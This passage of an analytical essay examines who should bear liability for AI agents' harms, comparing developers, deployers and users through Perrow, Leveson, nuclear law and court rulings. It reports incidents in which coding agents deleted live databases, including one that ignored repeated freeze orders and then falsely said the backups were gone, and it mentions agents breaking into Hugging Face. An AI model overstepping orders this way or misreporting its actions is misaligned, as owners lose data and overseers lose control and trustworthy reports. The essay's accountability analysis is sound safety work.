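California's law removes an excuse, but a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. That may be impossible under the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible.

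Existing law can sometimes make an AI developer liable even when its contract assigns responsibility to the customer. A court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A rejected applicant may therefore be able to sue the software's maker as well as the employer. PYMNTS quotes a law firm's warning that contracts between businesses and their suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators". This limits the protection a developer gets from terms that make its business customers responsible for everything an AI agent produces.

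### Two companies that tried to pass on the blame

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), held the airline just as responsible for its chatbot's statements to customers as for the content of its website. Air Canada was the only defendant, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's developer should share the cost.

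Google both builds and runs the AI that writes summaries above its search results. In January 2026 two Munich publishers found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a company name with the German word for "scam", and that this search produced a summary beginning with "Yes". The summary accused the publishers of dubious practices, listed their supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. It also tied them to another company, but none of the linked pages made that connection.

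In a judgment of 28 May, the regional court LG München I (2026) banned Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the AI had organised and worded it and had added claims found in no source. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also called Google a provider under the AI Act, though it decided the case under German law on business reputation.

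Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that someone who makes a statement is not normally excused because others could check it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. The publishers also had nobody else to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusation.

The ruling is only a preliminary injunction. Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's position that the summaries "reflect" information already on the web. Because the publishers had complained in February, the court left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains.

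In both cases, the company that addressed the public under its own name was held responsible for its AI's statements. But the Munich court relied on the fact that only Google could influence the system. When a bank builds an assistant on a developer's model, both companies have some influence, and neither ruling covers how to divide the loss between them.

### Why hold deployers and users responsible?

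Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is responsible for what its human writers publish and for the contracts its employees sign in its name. If it could avoid that responsibility by using AI for the same work, it would have a reason to replace people with a system that makes more mistakes.

Deployers also make decisions that developers cannot make for them. Hennis imagines a sales team that lets an agent change its customer records and asks it to merge the duplicates. The agent merges two records that weren't duplicates, and a customer's history disappears. The developer is responsible for any fault in how the agent compares records, while the team is responsible for allowing changes without a review and for giving an untested instruction.

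A user may know things about the case that no developer could. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs. One pointed out that the best drug according to the guidelines may be wrong for a patient with early dementia who forgets to take it three times a day, or for someone who struggles to get to the pharmacy without a car. Such facts are often missing from the patient's chart. The doctor knows them and can reject the recommendation, which is a good reason to hold the doctor responsible for the prescription.

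Permission is a weaker basis for blaming users than it first appears, because a user may sincerely grant an agent access that the user had no power to grant. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court did so because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had. An appeal is pending.

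The argument also depends on people being able to decline to use the system. A doctor can often ignore its recommendation, but an employee may have to follow it or explain why not.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controls, and so protects the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her idea is close to Perrow's view of "operator error" as a political category. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites her account of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the terms of its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

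Several studies in 2026 looked for this pattern among people who work with AI. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers and found that their position depended on who made the decision. Clinicians used AI as an assistant and kept the final say. In banks, software approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain the result to customers without knowing the reasons. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Two others described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or natural disasters, but the software offered little way to record these circumstances. In the third group, software set schedules or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow, and they had to justify any departure.

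The bankers fit Elish's description best, because they answered for decisions they had not made, while the clinicians mostly don't fit it. But the bankers faced disappointed customers, which is different from taking the blame for an accident or paying damages. Each AI role also came almost entirely from one industry, so the interviews don't show how much of the bankers' experience came from the AI's role and how much from working in a bank.

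Doctors expect to bear the legal blame. "It's my license that's on the line, not the AI's," one told Mansi and colleagues. Several were unsure whether ticking a box to correct the tool would create a medical record that a patient's lawyer could use against them. One would give the tool only text already in the patient's notes. If real users behave this way, fear of blame will cut off the reports that a developer needs to correct its model. Pilots sent the FAA no reports in the first six months of its 1975 programme for much the same reason. But these doctors were reacting to an imaginary product, and their expectations may not match what a court would decide.

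In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who would be responsible if an AI agent prescribed a drug and the patient had a serious reaction. On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the developer, the regulator and the health system than to the clinician and the patient. They assigned the clinician more responsibility when the agent had passed on the case and the clinician had reviewed it and agreed. Many comments expressed fear that liability would fall on clinicians by default. Most respondents worked in one university-associated hospital system, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, their distinction is sensible, because clinicians have some control over cases they review and none over cases they never see.

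Employers can create crumple zones even when they are trying to be responsible. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes advice from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group to "name a human accountable for every decision" and also to govern the whole system, including its developers. Governing the whole system takes far more work than writing a name on a form, and the named employee may have had no say in what the agent was allowed to do.

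### Where do jurors put the blame?

A court can't make an AI system pay, so any blame people first place on the AI has to be reassigned to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied how 199 Americans acting as jurors would reassign it. In each of two invented cases, such as an AI agent deleting business data, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

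Three participants gave the same first verdict, in a case about a leaked manuscript, but changed it in different ways:

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

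The first participant moved all the AI's fault to the deployer. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion, and the third blamed the victim and user more while letting the deployer off lightly. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user, though much of this was proportional adjustment like the second participant's. By a stricter standard, which only the third participant's verdict meets, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts. Those 26 were about 7% of all the verdicts in the analysis, most of which had not blamed the AI. The cases did not separate developers from deployers, so the results cannot show which group jurors would rather blame.

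Other experiments give mixed support to Elish. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person doing the same work. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that using a support system to limit overseers to a single option did not change how responsible they considered the AI's developer. However, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people blamed the user less when the scenario included a developer, and still held the developer responsible. Readers of an accident report that leaves out the developer may therefore blame the user more.

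### Nuclear law names one operator

Nuclear law avoids much of this argument by deciding in advance who pays. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, a plant's operator is liable for the harm an accident does to other people, even if the operator was not careless. Victims generally cannot sue the company that designed or built the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A supplier can still be liable in principle, but the insurance and industry funds under the Act cover suppliers as well as operators.

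The official commentary on the Paris Convention gives two reasons for channelling liability to the operator. Victims don't have to work out which of many contractors caused the accident, and the contractors don't each have to insure against the same disaster, which leaves more insurance available to the operator. There was also a commercial reason, since American reactor makers told Congress in the 1950s that they would not build plants without protection from ruinous claims. Total liability is also usually capped. Kierans and colleagues note that the American cap is the most insurance the industry can obtain, and that it does not limit the damage an accident could do.

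Channelling takes away one of the maker's reasons to build a safe reactor, since the maker will not have to compensate the neighbours after an accident. But a regulator still has to approve the design, and the plant's owner can demand guarantees or sue the maker over its own losses, as the owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock and Wilcox. Few reactor accidents have harmed the public, so the effect of the missing incentive is hard to measure. Confusion inside Babcock and Wilcox explains its failure to pass on its engineers' warnings under this system better than any calculation about liability does.

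For AI, the effect of channelling all liability to the operator would depend on who counted as the operator. A nuclear operator is a licensed and insured company, which a small clinic using an AI agent may not be. If the clinic were solely liable, it might be unable to pay patients' claims, and the developer, the only party able to retrain the model, would lose a reason to do so. If the developer were the operator, victims could sue a company with more money, and the developer could no longer escape liability by blaming the user. Trahan's draft bill comes close to this.

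Kierans and colleagues assume that the AI company is the operator. They point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and conclude that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. This conclusion follows fairly easily when the developer runs the model itself. But when a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else runs it, the developer is more like the reactor's maker, which nuclear law largely exempts from liability.

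## Which error-inducing features change hands when the operator changes?

The law can decide who pays for an accident without deciding whose conduct made it likely. Perrow judged shipping by the conduct that made its accidents likely. If we judge frontier AI the same way, the result may depend on whether we treat the developer, the deployer or the user as the operator. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a customer's database in an accident that involved all three.

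### The Replit case

Replit's customers describe the software they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using the agent to make an app for members of SaaStr, a community he founded for people building software companies. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was therefore the developer, Replit the deployer and Lemkin the user.

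SaaStr's own account describes nine days and more than 100 hours of work with the agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and he repeated such warnings eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, but this was false, and he recovered the data.

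Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but other details are less certain. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact instructions or the full sequence of events, and considers "production" a grand term for a project he had put together quickly to test the product. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, responded that it had panicked and ignored instructions. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had also been wrong about the backups.

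Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" two days after Lemkin posted about it. Replit began separating customers' development databases from those holding live data, and started work on a mode for discussing plans without changing anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was already in beta and would reach all users automatically within weeks. Replit's documentation now describes the agent as working on the development database, so its changes there do not directly alter live data. Neither Fortune nor The Stack includes any response from Anthropic.

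Suppose Lemkin was the operator. He didn't know that the test and live versions of his app shared a database, and he believed the agent about the backups, although Replit's introductory guide described how to restore them. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. But he had given the right order many times, and SaaStr maintains that Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. Similarly, the helmsman of the Torrey Canyon turned the wheel and nothing happened. Lemkin's mistakes look largely like forced errors.

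Treating Replit as the operator explains more of the accident. Replit had let the agent reach live data, kept test and live data in one database, and provided no planning mode. According to TechTarget, Masad also said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, which may be why it was wrong about the backups. Replit could correct all of this, while Lemkin could correct very little of it. But Replit is an unusual deployer because the agent is its product, whereas a bank that puts an assistant on its website is still mainly a bank. Replit was therefore both manufacturer and operator to Lemkin.

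The case for treating Anthropic as the operator is that its models carried on after an order to stop and then reported something untrue. But Replit's instructions and tools also influenced that behaviour, and an outsider would need both companies' records to separate Replit's influence from Anthropic's. Anthropic also did not decide what the agent could access, and the same disobedience would have been only a nuisance if the models had been working on a copy of the data.

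Other users have drawn different conclusions from similar accidents. Fortune (2026) describes a user, Grigorev, whose agent erased a live system because a small setup mistake on a new laptop led it to misidentify what was safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff and blamed himself, saying he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users decide how often it checks with them before acting, and Grigorev said he had removed such checks by letting the agent do the whole job.

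In another 2026 case, an agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent deleted them with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent came from a coding tool called Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI accidents, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed "systemic failures" at his AI and cloud suppliers.

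Grigorev is like the pilots who freely blame themselves in reports to NASA, while Crane is like an airline complaining about its suppliers. In all three cases, an agent had the power to delete live data.

### Economic pressure on whoever is in command

Seven features for comparing the possible operators come from Perrow's reasons for condemning shipping, his classes of victims, and his praise for aviation's reporting system. Economic pressure, the first item on his list, is best documented for developers.

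The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026) reported that by early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

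These accounts show that people close to the work are worried, but they are weaker evidence that commercial pressure is the reason. Staff can disagree about a danger even when no one is rushing them, and people who resign in protest are not a representative sample. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he considered current models low-risk.

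The best evidence on the other side is a delay Anthropic imposed on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The delay suggests that Anthropic's management can resist the kind of time pressure that led the captain of the Torrey Canyon to take a dangerous channel to save about six hours. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which probably costs it more in sales than the pretraining delay.

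However, smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay was also one company's decision, which its management can reverse. Developers therefore seem to face real pressure, which they sometimes resist.

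There is much less evidence about deployers. Lemkin remarked that Replit's agent was only nine months old and that companies selling such tools were improving them very quickly. Replit sold the agent before separating live data from test data. It may have done so because it was in a hurry, or because it overlooked the problem.

Users often put pressure on themselves. As far as is known, nobody told Lemkin to work for 100 hours or Grigorev to give up his checks. They wanted the work done, and the agent was fast. An employee who has to use an agent to meet a manager's target is closer to a ship's captain under pressure to catch a tide, but none of the three users was in that position. The verdict on this feature hardly changes if we treat users rather than developers as the operators, though only the evidence on developers is substantial.

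### Does the command structure fit the work?

Perrow's objection to the authoritarian order on ships rests on a broader claim in his 1982 paper for the Navy, that central control and fixed rules suit routine tasks. For unusual tasks, the people who meet the problem need the freedom to decide and enough knowledge to decide well. Perrow also describes jobs that combine long periods of watching with short bursts of urgent decisions, and admits that organisational theory had not yet produced a sensible design for them.

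People who supervise AI agents, whether users or a deployer's employees, often have this kind of job. Nothing needs their attention for hours, and then they have a moment, which for Crane would have been nine seconds, to notice that the agent is about to delete something.

Work at a developer is seldom routine, so its staff need discretion, but an escaping agent also has to be stopped quickly. Aircraft carriers partly solve this problem. Dulac and colleagues note that even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, but that low-ranking sailors may not decide to go ahead with one. A developer could likewise let any employee stop a run but only senior staff restart it. But the power to stop a run is of little use to people who don't know what their colleagues have seen, as OpenAI's accident in July 2026 showed.

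Deployers can limit what an agent is able to do as well as what it has been told to do. Replit did this when it moved the agent to a separate database. Larger organisations do not necessarily do better. In 2025 researchers at MIT PSAS, a safety engineering group, examined the software that helps clinicians make decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They found recurring weaknesses, including inadequate oversight and no clear owner for the software's clinical rules. Much of this software is not frontier AI, but a hospital that deploys an AI agent will need the same kind of oversight.

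A user may command an agent mostly in name. The National Academies describe a similar arrangement on ships near port, where the captain is legally in command but a local pilot usually directs the vessel. This unclear division of authority has contributed to some accidents. But the pilot knows the harbour and stands beside the captain, whereas Lemkin lacked the agent's knowledge of the system and had no reliable way to stop the agent. The verdict on this feature therefore changes from mixed for developers and deployers to clearly bad for users.

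### Are developers' staff like pilots and users like sailors?

Perrow thought operators with status and a strong union were harder to blame and better able to influence designs. Developers' staff have that status. Newspapers report their fears, their employers respond in public, and many of the staff understand the technology better than any regulator.

However, they don't have a pilot's authority to refuse. A captain who thinks an aircraft is unsafe can refuse to fly it. Coxon and Robinson objected by leaving, which does not by itself stop a training run. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too. A developer might have to slow down if enough scarce specialists left together, but if only a few left, it would carry on with fewer people inclined to object. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work is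 closer to a pilot's authority, but it applies only after the most serious alerts.

Developers' staff also lack an established association with the money and expertise to investigate accidents, so they have little of pilots' organised power, despite having much of their status. In *Safety-III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the pilots' association as an example of a group that raises safety concerns with the rest of its industry. An employee who speaks to a journalist can make a danger public but cannot require the company to hand over its records.

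A deployer's crew are the employees who use the system it buys, and they may have no say in the purchase. When the Department of Veterans Affairs replaced its patient records system, it left clinical experts out of the buying process, according to MIT PSAS. The new system had a 39% defect rate in its clinical data dictionary, and usability flaws contributed to patient harm and deaths. The clinicians were in much the same position as sailors who have to run whatever boiler the Navy orders, although the records system was an ordinary commercial product and not an AI agent.

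Users are harder to generalise about. Lemkin had no training in how Replit stored his data, and no association to investigate for him. But his audience was large enough that Replit's chief executive replied within two days, and he could stop using the product whenever he liked. He was more like someone who buys a small boat and takes it out without lessons than like a sailor. An employee who has to use an agent chosen by a manager has neither advantage, and is much more like the sailor.

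More training would help only up to a point. Leveson argues that people can correct a dangerous situation only if the system shows them, accurately and in time, that something is wrong. A course might have taught Lemkin to doubt the agent's statement about the backups, but it would not have shown him what the agent was about to delete.

### Who bears the loss?

The industry's structure and insurance are the features with the least evidence. Perrow thought they let shipowners pass their losses on to others. AI developers' contracts similarly make customers responsible for what an agent does, although courts may not always accept this. Replit offered Lemkin a refund, but that would not have replaced his records if the backups had failed. No insurer appears in any of the three database cases.

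The PocketOS case shows how dividing a system among several companies can cause trouble. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS depended on all three. Anthropic could expect Cursor to limit what the agent did, Cursor could expect PocketOS to limit the agent's access, and PocketOS could expect Railway to keep backups out of the agent's reach. Each expectation would have been reasonable, but an accident could still happen.

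An airline could demand that its suppliers deal with such problems, but most deployers probably can't. Even the Department of Veterans Affairs, an enormous customer, has struggled to do so. The estimated cost of its new records system rose from $16 billion to $50 billion, and many faults remained after the department paused the rollout in 2023. A start-up that builds on a frontier model has far less influence over its supplier.

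Developers are the easiest to regulate because they are few, large and identifiable. The European Union has special duties for the developers of the most capable models, while its rules for deployers of high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply. Thousands of deployers would also be harder to inspect, and people who use AI privately are largely outside the European rules. Nobody needed a licence to give Replit's agent access to a live database. Regulation therefore decreases as users take over more of the operation. Even developers are regulated unevenly, since much of the danger may arise before a model is on the market.

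The identity of the victims gives the opposite result. When developers' own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm was to Hugging Face's systems, not to those of the people running the test. So when the developer is the operator, the victims of smaller accidents are usually customers and bystanders. Developers' staff would be victims too only in a catastrophe of the kind Coxon fears, along with everyone else and the generations that would otherwise follow. The deployer is also partly shielded, as in the Replit case, where the company risked its reputation but the data at risk was Lemkin's.

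Lemkin shared in the harm, as a pilot does in a crash. Whether the operator shares in the harm is the one feature on which AI looks better if the user is treated as the operator. But the operator's exposure to harm doesn't protect everyone. The executives in Lemkin's database had no part in his experiment, and PocketOS's failure also hurt the car rental businesses that relied on it. An employee who misuses an agent may harm only the employer's customers.

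### How quickly do warnings spread?

When a developer runs its own model, it can get feedback quickly, but outsiders learn only what the developer publishes or what victims notice.

Replit also responded quickly. Masad said that staff had worked over the weekend, and SaaStr reports that Replit announced the main changes within 72 hours of the accident. But Lemkin had made the failure public, and a customer with fewer followers might have waited longer. The MIT researchers found that at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which doesn't face that kind of public pressure from day to day, feedback on decision-support software was late or went unused, and staff learned too little from past events.

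Users notice some failures immediately, such as an empty database, but they are much worse at warning one another. A pilot's report to NASA can become an alert to every airline, whereas Lemkin's warning reached only people who saw his posts or read about them. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of such cases, but companies don't have to change their products in response.

PocketOS lost its data after Replit had already dealt with the same general danger. Replit's fix protected Replit's customers, but no equivalent of an airworthiness directive required other companies to check whether their agents could also delete live data.

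### The three assessments together

In the table, "bad" means the feature resembles what Perrow found in shipping, and "mixed" means some of the evidence points towards aviation. "Thin" marks a judgement that rests on a few cases or mainly on analogy.

| Feature | Developer as operator | Deployer as operator | User as operator | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pressure | Bad, though Anthropic's delay shows some resistance | Bad (thin) | Bad, but often self-imposed (thin) | Hardly |
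| Fit between command and work | Mixed: staff can stop runs but may lack information | Mixed: permissions can limit agents, but oversight may be poor (thin) | Bad: the user gives orders but may be unable to enforce them | Yes, it gets worse for users |
| Status and organisation of the crew | Mixed: high status, little organised power | Bad: staff may have no say in what they use (thin) | Bad for employees; mixed for customers who can leave (thin) | Yes |
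| Industry structure and insurance | Bad: contracts pass on losses (thin) | Bad: little influence over suppliers (thin) | Bad: refunds may not cover losses (thin) | Not on present evidence |
| Reach of regulation | Mixed: few companies, some special duties | Bad for now: many companies, postponed rules | Bad: little regulation of private use | Yes, it gets worse for users |
| Victims | Bad: mostly customers and bystanders | Bad: mostly customers and bystanders (thin) | Mixed: users often share the harm | Yes, it gets better for users |
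| Feedback | Mixed: fast, but open only by choice | Mixed: fast at Replit, slow elsewhere (thin) | Bad: users notice some failures but cannot easily warn others (thin) | Yes, it gets worse for users |

Counting the table's cells would be a mistake, because the features are not equally important and several depend on one another. For example, an agent that can delete live data without permission puts the user in a poor position to command it and also creates more victims. The table does show that the assessment depends a good deal on who counts as the operator. The operators look like a badly trained crew with little protection if we think mainly of users, but like skilled people under pressure if we think of developers.

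The deployer column has the most cells with little evidence. This is awkward because deployers may correspond to shipowners, who were Perrow's main concern in shipping. Developers have published many of their own accidents, and users complain on social media, but a bank whose AI agent makes a mistake may have no reason to tell anyone except the customer.

### Leveson's alternative

One could reply that nobody needs to choose an operator at all. Leveson's STAMP approach treats an accident as a failure of control. Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that its basic unit is a feedback loop. A controller, who may be a person, software, a manager or a regulator, acts to keep something within safe limits. The controller relies on a picture of what is happening, which feedback keeps up to date. If that picture is wrong, the controller can make a dangerous decision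 even when every machine works properly.

An investigator draws these loops as one linked structure, with product development on one side and operation on the other. Each side runs from governments and managers down to the people and machines that do the work. The investigator then asks why the whole structure failed to prevent the loss. The analysis should include the manufacturer's assumptions about how customers will use its product and the customers' reports of what actually happens.

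Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014. The plant was restarting after maintenance, and staff were warming its reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. A safety system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

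The operators had turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot, and had not acted on alarms. Leveson thinks many investigations would have stopped there. But nobody had trained the operators to start up the plant, and the automatic controls, which were set for normal running, gave them little help. They expected alarms and changes in pressure during a start-up. The protective devices had worked as their designers intended. Shell had already had similar incidents at other sites, but the people who analysed Moerdijk's hazards still misunderstood them. The Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

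The same analysis applies to the Replit case. Lemkin wrongly believed that his test and live data were separate. His order to freeze the code went to the agent as text, and nothing forced it to obey. The agent then gave him false feedback about the backups. Replit could have limited the agent's access but had not, and Anthropic had trained the models but did not control the database. One can describe these faults and decide how to correct them without naming any one party as the operator.

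Researchers also applied the method to makers and operators in aviation in a 2025 study, listed by MIT PSAS, of the Sikorsky S-92A helicopter. FAA exemptions allow the S-92A to fly to offshore platforms, although its certification does not cover landings on raised decks. The researchers analysed a hypothetical accident based closely on a real incident and found unsafe decisions by the flight crews, the companies that ran the helicopters, the manufacturer and the FAA. A study of the operators alone would have missed the decisions by the manufacturer and the FAA.

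Some evidence suggests that the approach finds dangers that older methods miss. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an experienced team using a standard method recommended 436 actions but overlooked a problem with a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team applied her method without knowing about the fire, and the researchers concluded that the standard method had left important gaps. The study covered only one plant, and John Thomas, who co-wrote it, often works with Leveson. No one has yet shown that her method can prevent accidents with frontier AI.

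### Leveson's criticism of Perrow

Leveson disagreed with Perrow well before 2026. In the 2011 paper, Dulac and colleagues, who include Leveson, credit Perrow with recognising the importance of complexity and coupling, but object that he seems to assume that an accident requires something to fail. Their counter-example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs opened during the descent and produced a signal that the software treated as a sign of landing, so the software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both behaved as their designers intended, but nobody had allowed for how they would affect each other.

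Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that the two rival schools confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but the specification may be dangerous. In her 2026 papers, Leveson adds that software does not wear out like a valve and usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe.

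This criticism is fair to Perrow's formal theory, which defines system accidents by the interaction of several failures, but less fair to the rest of his work. In 2008 he described a soldier whose targeting device reset its coordinates when he changed the battery, as its programmers had designed it to do. The criticism also only partly applies to AI agents. Replit's database correctly carried out a valid command, but an agent that keeps making changes after an order to stop has failed by any ordinary standard.

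Leveson's other objection, that Perrow is too pessimistic, matters more in practice here. Dulac and colleagues observe that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and left plenty of room between aircraft, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Replit similarly put a second database between the agent and live data. This should prevent a whole class of accidents without Replit having to predict every mistake the agent might make.

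### What does a verdict on a whole industry add?

Leveson's approach divides the question of who operates AI into smaller ones. Each of her control loops needs somebody with responsibility, authority and accountability for the result. An investigator still has to decide whether Anthropic, Replit or Lemkin should have made sure that the freeze was enforced. The answer may be different for the next fault, and allowing for that is an advantage over choosing one operator for everything.

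Judging an industry as a whole can explain why the same fault recurs. An investigation of Replit might end with a separate database and a better restore function. Only someone looking at the whole industry would ask why PocketOS could still lose its data in much the same way, and whether agents need something like airworthiness directives. Leveson also wants investigators to look for industry-wide causes, such as production pressure and poor learning from incidents, so her approach is compatible with Perrow's wider question. Legislators and insurers also have to deal with classes of companies and cannot wait for a detailed study of each one.

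Calling AI error-inducing leaves out the detail that people need to make repairs. Replit can't learn from that verdict which permission to remove, and Anthropic can't learn whether its models ignored an order because of their training. The verdict also groups together companies that behave quite differently. Leveson's method can preserve these differences, but it requires people inside each company to explain what they knew and why they acted as they did. Outsiders seldom have that access to a frontier developer.

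Labeling an industry error-inducing can also make the evidence worse. Leveson cites efforts in some industries to reward the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. The groups reported fewer minor incidents, nobody investigated the causes, and serious accidents increased. If mainly the developers and deployers that publish their failures get a reputation as error-inducing, others will have a good reason not to publish theirs.
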